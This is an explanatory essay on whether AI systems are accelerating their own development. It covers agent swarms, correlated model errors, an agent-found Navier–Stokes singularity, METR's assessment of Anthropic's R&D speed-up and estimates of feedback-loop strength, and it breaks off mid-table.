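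Adding researchers can't remove every delay. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Jones equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In reality, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

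The longest wait is usually for the training run, which can take three months or more. If a company takes a year to develop each new model, including three months for the final run, making everything else instantaneous would only quadruple its pace. Companies can avoid some of the waiting by improving an existing model through post-training, and more efficient algorithms could shorten the run. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much either approach can help.

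## Does combining many similar AI systems multiply their ability?

A company that has built one capable AI researcher can run thousands of copies if it has enough chips. Together, the copies might solve problems that none of them could solve alone. The company could then gain ability just by adding computers, and self-improvement would depend less on how good each new model is. But the copies might only do the same kinds of work faster, in which case the hardest problems would still require a better model.

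There are four main ways to combine AI systems:

- In repeated attempts, many systems try the same problem separately, and the group keeps any answer that works.
- In voting, each system gives its own judgement, and the group adopts the average or the most common answer.
- In a division of labour, each system does a different part of the job.
- In pooling, the systems share what they have learned, so that each can build on the others' results.

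A large enough group of AI systems might become what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a "collective superintelligence", a system of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. Human history offers some support for this, since people now achieve far more together than they did ten thousand years ago with much the same brains. Bostrom expected such a group to do best on problems that break into parts its members can solve and check separately.

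In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each built for a limited job. Some of the services would develop new ones, so the collection could improve itself even if no single system did.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in many fields and much faster than a person. Naam points out that the intelligence of each system is crucial to this premise. The premise therefore gives no reason to think that millions of mediocre systems would together match a genius.

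Drexler's services differ from one another, as do the people in Hanson's community of tool builders, but copies of one model have the same training and tend to have the same weaknesses. The effect of this similarity depends on how the copies are combined.

### Many attempts at one problem

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

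1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, a hundred independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 63 percent. If the chance starts at 0.01 percent, a hundred attempts raise it to only about 1 percent. More attempts therefore help most with problems that a model can already solve occasionally. If the chance of success per attempt is a hundred times lower, a company needs about a hundred times as many attempts to have the same chance of solving the problem.

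Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), using models that are now long out of date. They gave one model up to 250 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the SWE-bench test. A single attempt fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs, but for 56 percent of them at least one of the 250 attempts worked. With repeated attempts, the weaker model therefore beat the best single-attempt system at the time, which scored 43 percent.

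The same result also shows that the model had a good chance of fixing some bugs and almost no chance of fixing others, which the average success rate hides. If the chance per attempt had been 15.9 percent for every bug, 20 independent attempts would have fixed 97 percent of them, but 44 percent remained unfixed after 250 attempts.

The group also has to recognise a right answer when it produces one. Software tests did this for the bugs. On mathematics questions, the models produced at least one right answer to more than 95 percent of the questions within 10,000 attempts. The researchers also tried to select an answer without knowing which was right, using votes and a second model that scored the answers. Both methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though further attempts produced right answers to more of the questions.

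### Voting and shared mistakes

Majority voting needs no outside check on the answers, but it makes the systems' most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. Suppose each of 101 systems answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 98 percent of the time. If each system is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent.

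Independence is a generous assumption. When systems estimate a quantity and the group takes the average, the errors cancel only to the extent that they differ. If every pair of systems has errors with correlation *c*, the average of *N* systems is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

| Systems | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
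| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2 |

Combined systems are worth at most 1/*c* independent ones, where *c* is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.1, even a billion systems are worth no more than ten independent ones. A company with that many would gain more by making them less alike than by adding more, since cutting the correlation to 0.01 would raise the limit to 100.

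Real models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options per question, random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. So mixing models from several companies helps less than we might hope, and it may help even less as models improve.

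This limit applies when answers are averaged or put to a vote, but not when agents search for a solution that can be reliably checked. If a thousand agents look for a faster piece of code, only one needs to find an unusual idea that works, because a test can identify it even if the others fail. Shared habits still reduce the variety of ideas the agents try, as Lambert and Salvaggio warned.

### Dividing the work

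Some tasks are easier to divide among agents than others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work independently, agents under a central coordinator, agents that talk to one another directly, and a mixture of the last two. The experiments cover 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same tools, prompts and compute as the single agent, so it couldn't outperform the single agent just by having more resources.

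A team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits into separate questions. But on a planning task in which every step depends on earlier ones, the teams did worse than one agent, in some cases by about 70 percent. Messages between agents use compute that a single agent could spend on the problem, and an agent that sees only part of a plan can easily make a choice that spoils the rest. But better models raised average performance in all five designs.

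Coordination can also limit the useful size of a team. A team of eight has 28 pairs of members who might need to talk, while a team of 10,000 has about 50 million. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) is named after Fred Brooks's book, which warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In the paper's experiments, teams of agents built applications, and each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both tokens per agent and total tokens rose. These results measure token use, so they don't show whether the larger teams wrote better software.

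Some companies have run much larger teams on jobs that would take people a long time. Cursor, which makes programming tools, had a swarm of agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* calls the browser a successful proof of concept but far short of polished software. The swarm also struggled to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation.

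In most of these teams, the models follow instructions about how to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that companies will increasingly train agents for teamwork, and there is some early evidence that this helps. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, trained a coordinator to split up a task and hand the parts to other agents, which it did not train further. According to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, the team finished 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 60.6 to 78.4 percent.

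That means 45 percent fewer failures, so the team did more than save time. But Moonshot reported the figures itself, and searching the web for facts is among the easiest kinds of research to divide. A trained team doing equally well on a long mathematical argument would be more surprising, because a single false step can invalidate everything after it.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

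The largest publicly described attempt of this kind was on a mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found a singularity. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, the company set groups of agents to work on every open prize problem. It used an unreleased model that was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Agents could write to others in their group, run code and read a stored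 copy of the internet.

OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It later used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. During the work, it also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model.

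A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, or about one message per 48,000 tokens, so the agents evidently spent far more of their output on working than on talking to one another. Across all the problems they produced about 300 billion tokens, which Simon Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

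The run combined repeated attempts, division into groups and pooled insights, with a reliable check at the end. It shows that a very large group of agents can make a major discovery, but not how much the size of the group contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to run the same model with the same hints, using one agent, a hundred and a thousand, and its account includes no such comparison. A much smaller group had already solved the Euler problem, and people decided where to send the agents next.

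The agents may also have started with more help than that. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same questions and had solved a different version of the Euler problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins and said that its model had solved Euler by totally different means, but the magazine adds that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

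The proof has held up well so far. OpenAI published it in Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step. The software can't check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant, so people still have to read that statement. Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, have rewritten the whole argument in a more readable form. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), they call OpenAI's work "a major advance" and give a simpler explanation of the flow's core. They complete the construction in *Part II* (2026) and claim no original contribution. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, have used OpenAI's solution to construct singularities near any given smooth flow.

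The prize is still undecided. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, defends taking time over the evaluation. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money. Its proof applies a smooth outside force to the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming a singularity without any such force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

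On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous of the prize problems. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he had not yet fully mastered. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. One mathematician working closely with a model can therefore reach a result at least as important as the swarm's. But the two cases may overlap, because one person can run many copies of a model, and Alpöge says his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages.

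### Speed or ability?

In October 2026, Naam argued that additional agents mainly let a company solve many problems sooner. In the experiments he reviewed, they did little to help a group solve harder problems. He thinks ability grows at best logarithmically with the number of agents and may level off completely, which would be among the steepest diminishing returns in AI. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

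He contrasts this with the assumptions behind forecasts of an intelligence explosion. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues assume a larger effect, with a doubling of research labour making software improve about 2.6 times as fast at a given level of software. That is an exponent of 1.4 on labour, which is also the average Ho and Whitfill estimated, though they considered it suspiciously high. The table shows what different assumptions imply for the rate of improvement. In the logarithmic column, the first doubling adds as much as it would with an exponent of 0.5, and each later doubling adds that same amount again.

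| Research labour | Exponent 1.4 | Exponent 0.5 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 times | 630 times | 10 times | 3.8 times |
| 10,000 times | 400,000 times | 100 times | 6.5 times |

An exponent of 1.4 is hard to defend for copies of a model that share a fixed number of chips. It implies that 10,000 times as many copies would improve software about 400,000 times as fast. Doubling the number of researchers can sometimes more than double their output, because they can specialise, but a gain that large from similar agents would be remarkable.

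Naam's evidence doesn't bear directly on this number, however, because Naam is concerned with how hard a problem a team can solve, and Chan and colleagues with how fast software improves. If enough useful problems are within reach, a team can speed up progress enormously without solving anything harder than one agent could. In the picture of apples on a tree, more robots clear the low branches sooner even if none can reach higher. The dispute therefore depends on how much of AI progress comes from many modest improvements and how much from a few ideas that no single agent would have. The NanoGPT competition had both, since most of its records were small but Muon alone cut the training time by a fifth.

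Naam expects self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs before it can sustain itself. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments haven't shown it. He acknowledges that the data are thin. One of his charts covers 100 agents, and another extends the curves to a billion. Curves fitted to small teams with simple instructions may not predict well how large teams trained to cooperate would perform. Moonshot's result suggests that training can improve a team's success rate as well as its speed.

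A lower exponent would not by itself rule out a runaway either. The return to research, *r*, depends on how fast efficiency grew compared with research effort, so fitting a smaller exponent to the same history also lowers the estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. As a result, *r* can stay the same while the acceleration becomes more gradual. But if returns are logarithmic, each doubling of labour would raise the rate of improvement by a smaller percentage than the last, and *r* would keep falling as the workforce grew, until the loop could no longer sustain itself.

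Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* takes a position between the two, concluding that automated research will probably still lead to an explosion but that the usual evidence is incomplete, especially on timing. Forecasters need to know how quickly technology increases the supply of research effort and how quickly it improves our ability to use more effort at once. If methods for organising agents improve slowly, a company could have millions of AI researchers and use most of them inefficiently for years.

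Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the question matters while the models themselves are improving so quickly. A company can wait for the next model instead of adding another million copies of the current one. But runaway growth requires the copies to help produce that next model, so progress would depend at least partly on how much they can do together.

### Pooling what each system learns

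AI systems can pool knowledge in a way that people can't. A company can train a model on one copy's success, and every copy then has the skill, much as Waymo's cars share what the fleet has learned. Dwarkesh Patel considers this "perfect knowledge transfer" one of AI's main advantages, along with the huge number of AIs that could exist.

Pooling can also turn speed into ability if a company uses the group's correct answers as synthetic data to train its next model. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in a hundred attempts. If the next model, trained on those successes, solves such problems half the time, it can do alone what previously took a large group. It may also solve slightly harder problems once in a hundred attempts, and the company can repeat the process with those. AlphaZero improved in a similar way.

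Naam's distinction between speed and ability is therefore more convincing for a single model than for a series of them. Improvement across a series still requires reliable checks and a few right answers to start with. If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce no right answers for the next model to learn from.

Sharing also happens between organisations, where it can change whether progress accelerates. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives each organisation a reproduction number, which is the amount an improvement adds to later research divided by how much harder it makes the next improvement. Progress accelerates when this number is above 1, the same threshold as in a closely related condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived. For a group, Burtsev puts each organisation's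 effects on itself and on the others in a matrix. Improvements grow if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, its overall growth factor, is above 1.

Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8. Alone, an improvement worth 1 would lead to further gains of 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. Now let each company also pass on gains worth 0.3 to the other:

| Round | Gain at company A | Gain at company B | Total |
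|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.33 |

The total grows by 10 percent a round, so together the two companies amplify their own progress, which neither could do alone. This requires gains to flow in both directions. If company A published everything but learned nothing from B, the gains would eventually fade.

Burtsev derives the result mathematically and doesn't measure how much AI companies learn from one another. Gains can spread through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. Muon, for example, spread from a public competition to Kimi K2. But companies also have strong reasons to keep their best methods secret. The model may also overstate the benefit of sharing, because it assumes that research at each company gets harder only as that company advances. If companies all draw on the same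 stock of ideas, one company's discovery leaves fewer for the rest.

Even moderate sharing would complicate any measurement made inside one company, because the company's own feedback loop could be too weak to sustain acceleration while the industry-wide loop was strong enough.

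## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its staff how much AI helps them, and their estimates have risen steeply. In October 2026, employees who used the company's most capable unreleased model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. A company whose research ran 12 times as fast would make a year's progress in a month, but Anthropic's benchmark scores have not improved at nearly that rate.

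People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a trial by METR (2025), 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it but felt like 80, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Economists and machine-learning experts were even further off, having predicted savings of 39 percent and 38 percent respectively, according to the study's abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

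The slowdown finding is probably out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and METR called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. By February 2026, METR was writing about how AI accelerates developers (METR, 2026). But the overestimate still matters for newer surveys. In a survey of 349 technical workers on METR's *Featured Research* page, the median estimate was that AI tools had changed the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. If those workers overestimated by the same factor as the developers in the trial, the true figure would be between 0.9 and 1.3.

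Surveys inside AI companies also have problems. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February 2026, it gave little weight to a staff survey because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also considered the October polls very weak evidence, because people had answered them with little effort and because a company speeds up less than its individual researchers do.

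The need for experiments could explain much of that gap. Suppose research effort is a weighted geometric mean of labour and experiment compute, with weights of 40 and 60 percent. Twelve times as much labour, with compute unchanged, then multiplies research effort by only 12^0.4, or about 2.7. The employees could therefore be right about their own speed-up even if the company as a whole is far from a twelvefold one.

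An outside estimate from earlier in the year was much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay published before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later.

### Counting code and experiments

Companies can also count what their researchers produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

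Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the number is still informative. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code means coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding would let them do only twice as much of both, so they would never write eight times the code. If research output is instead the geometric mean of the two, eight times the code raises it to about 2.8 times its earlier level.

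The argument depends on a line of code being as useful as it was before 2025. Coding agents may write longer programs for the same job, and now that code is easier to produce, researchers may write it for ideas they would once have dropped. One reader of Kwa's note reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.

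According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Anthropic counts only merged code, which excludes rejected code. But its reviewers were struggling to keep up with the volume, so they may have accepted code that they would once have sent back.

OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile with a large speed-up. *Research acceleration*, its September 2026 report, found that the number of tokens AI produced per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments rose only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens were the sole cause of the extra experiments, this would be a power law with an exponent of about 0.1, which means very steeply diminishing returns. This comparison may understate the agents' contribution, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments a company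 can run, and agents could improve the choice of experiments or prevent failed runs without raising the count. But OpenAI's agents also succeeded without help mainly on short tasks. A person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long.

Anthropic's index of the work that Claude "leads" has grown faster than any of these measures, from under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The index measures how much work people delegate, not how much time they save. If the tasks that Claude led had once taken 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, research would be about 1.35 times as fast overall. Claude's help with other tasks would increase this figure, and time spent supervising Claude would reduce it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

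### Research without a supervisor

If AI could do good research alone, companies could add researchers by running more copies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

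Two cases can't establish a success rate, and people who had spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. But the pattern matches what the companies report. AI is good at building and running experiments and much weaker at deciding which results matter. It could therefore still speed up development a lot as long as people supply the judgement, but only a study of a whole company can show how much.

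### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR carried out such a study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's records of training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

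The main measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all the evidence together, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

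Estimating this kind of trend requires many models, because each score is imprecise. Epoch AI, for example, gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ECI of 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. At the recent pace, that range covers more than half a year of progress. METR could use three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times without some of these newer data. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

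METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, so this does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure of this number and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If that guess is right, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without the additional help from AI, compared with 1.9 times with it.

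Most of that help comes from AI working as an assistant. Staff told METR that AI's fully autonomous contributions were still a small part of the acceleration, although METR saw signs that this part would soon grow. This fits the rejections that Kirgis and colleagues reported, since an agent can save its user weeks of engineering even if it can't produce an acceptable paper.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. This is some evidence against Whitfill and Wu's most pessimistic estimate, in which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing, so the company has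 not yet had to test how much AI labour can achieve with a fixed number of chips.

### Doubts about the estimate

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

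The redactions are a smaller problem for the claim that Anthropic sped up than for the claim that AI caused the speedup. METR could publish its estimate of 1.9 with the interval, but most of the evidence about causes and bottlenecks is redacted. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

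Anthropic doesn't seem to have exaggerated its own speed. In August, it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the document, and that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR said that the public version understated the overall acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The finding went against what METR's own team had expected, which makes wishful thinking less likely.

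The measurement has several weaknesses. The benchmarks behind AECI consist of tasks that a computer or a marking scheme can check, and models may improve faster on these than on the rest of research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the data. The estimate was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for this lower estimate is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would probably make 1.9 an overestimate. Another is that competitors tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

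The years before October 2025 may also be a poor baseline, since METR concedes that growth from 2023 to 2025 could have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were a quarter higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration would be 1.5 times. Part of the acceleration may come from a better training method that people invented. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, before OpenAI had introduced the first reasoning model.

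Given these objections, the true figure could be lower than 1.9, but it could also be higher, since AI may be helping more with work that the benchmarks don't cover. The objections give less reason to think that nothing has changed, because even the lowest result of the alternative analyses, 1.1, is a small acceleration. But METR studied only one company, and OpenAI's growth in experiments was modest, so some laboratories may not have doubled their pace.

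### Why a speed-up can fade

Progress at twice the old rate does not by itself amount to self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's outside inputs were still growing. METR ruled out that training compute had begun to grow *faster*, but Anthropic's progress may still have depended on compute continuing to grow at the existing rate.

Suppose AI makes research twice as fast and then stops getting better at it. If the company keeps adding people and chips at the usual rate, progress can continue at the new pace for years without speeding up further. If the company stops adding them, progress slows as ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, as in the earlier tables, research falls back to its original pace once algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled. If efficiency had been doubling every 12 months before the speed-up, that takes just over 17 months. Benchmark scores from the first year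 could look the same whether the speed-up was about to fade, stay constant or grow.

To tell these futures apart, we need to know how much each improvement in AI adds to the research behind the next. The product in Cunningham and colleagues' three-part condition measures this effect, the strength of the loop, which must be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate in September 2026, two months before METR's assessment. They assume a return to research, *r*, of 1. They also assume that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points, which is the slope of 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm from the scaling data. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1 percent. One full point must therefore raise it by about 15 percent:

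1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

For the actual figure, they use reports of how much AI helps engineers. Since the launch of coding agents, the reported uplift had reached about fourfold while ECI rose by 16 points:

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

Each point has thus been associated with about 8.7 percent more research effort. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

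The estimate is fragile, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on reports of the kind that METR's trial called into question, and it counts a fourfold speedup in an engineer's work as a fourfold increase in the whole research effort. If the true uplift were twofold, each point would add only about 4 percent. If the return to research, *r*, were above about 1.8, however, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of *r* for language models, based on published papers, is 1.89.

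An average since the launch of coding agents can also hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing. Anthropic's polls don't clearly show an increase. Employees' estimates of their own productivity doubled in a few months, from about 6 times to 12 times. At 1.9 times the recent public trend, models would gain 8 ECI points in about three and a half months. If they gained that much while the estimates doubled, estimated productivity again rose by about 9 percent per point. If they gained only 4.5 points, the same doubling would have reached the threshold.

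Ramez Naam is more pessimistic and estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. If his estimate refers to the same product, it means a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Under the assumptions of Cunningham and colleagues, that would give a total uplift of only 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 points, instead of fourfold. The upper end happens to match the growth in experiments at OpenAI, so the two estimates differ by about as much as engineers' reports differ from OpenAI's count of experiments.

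The next table shows what these strengths would mean for a company that froze its staff and chips, again with β at 0.5.

| Strength of the loop | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback from AI) | 41% longer |
| 0.1 to 0.2 (Naam) | 32–37% longer |
| 0.56 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 16% longer |
| 1 (threshold) | The same |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter |

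Progress would slow down without new people and chips under both estimates. AI would hardly delay the slowdown under Naam's estimate, but would already offset more than half of it under Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

METR's assessment allows a rough check that doesn't depend on people's impressions of how fast they work. The figures used earlier imply that Anthropic's old rate of progress was about 10 ECI points a year from training compute and 7 from better algorithms. Compute didn't start to grow faster, so the check assumes that all the extra progress came from algorithms, and also that AI was responsible for 80 percent of it. An overall speed-up of 1.9 times then means that AI made algorithmic progress about 2.7 times as fast. The table converts this into a loop strength, keeping *r* at 1 and the rise in ability at 16 points. The last column allows for duplicated work by assuming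 that the pace of research rises only with the square root of effort.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up of algorithmic progress from AI | Loop strength, pace proportional to effort | Loop strength, pace rises with square root of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.9 times | 2.7 times | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 4.8 times | 0.6 | 1.3 |

METR's central estimate therefore makes Naam's range look too low, although the bottom of METR's range is still compatible with it. The central estimate fits that of Cunningham and colleagues fairly well. It also makes it harder to rule out that the loop is close to the threshold, since one of the six values is above 1 and another is not far below it. All the values would be lower if the models gained more than 16 points between the periods METR compared, or if AI's share of the acceleration over the whole year was below 80 percent,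 as METR's doubts about late 2025 suggest.

Anthropic could narrow this range without publishing its methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to disclose how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw Anthropic's data on at least the first of these. If the report McCandlish promised includes these figures, outsiders could calculate the strength of the loop from a company's own records instead of inferring it from benchmark scores and polls.

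## If growth became self-sustaining, how fast and how far could it go?

In the Jones equation, algorithmic efficiency can become infinite on a definite date, but the equation leaves out the generation time, which is how long each round of self-improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) works out how growth changes when that time is included.

### Why infinity requires ever shorter generations

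Each generation adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many generations occur before then. The table starts from an ability of 2 and compares generations that always take six months with generations that start at six months and take half as long each time.

| Generation | Ability if each generation doubles it | Ability if each generation squares it | Months elapsed, fixed time | Months elapsed, halving time |
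|---|---|---|---|---|
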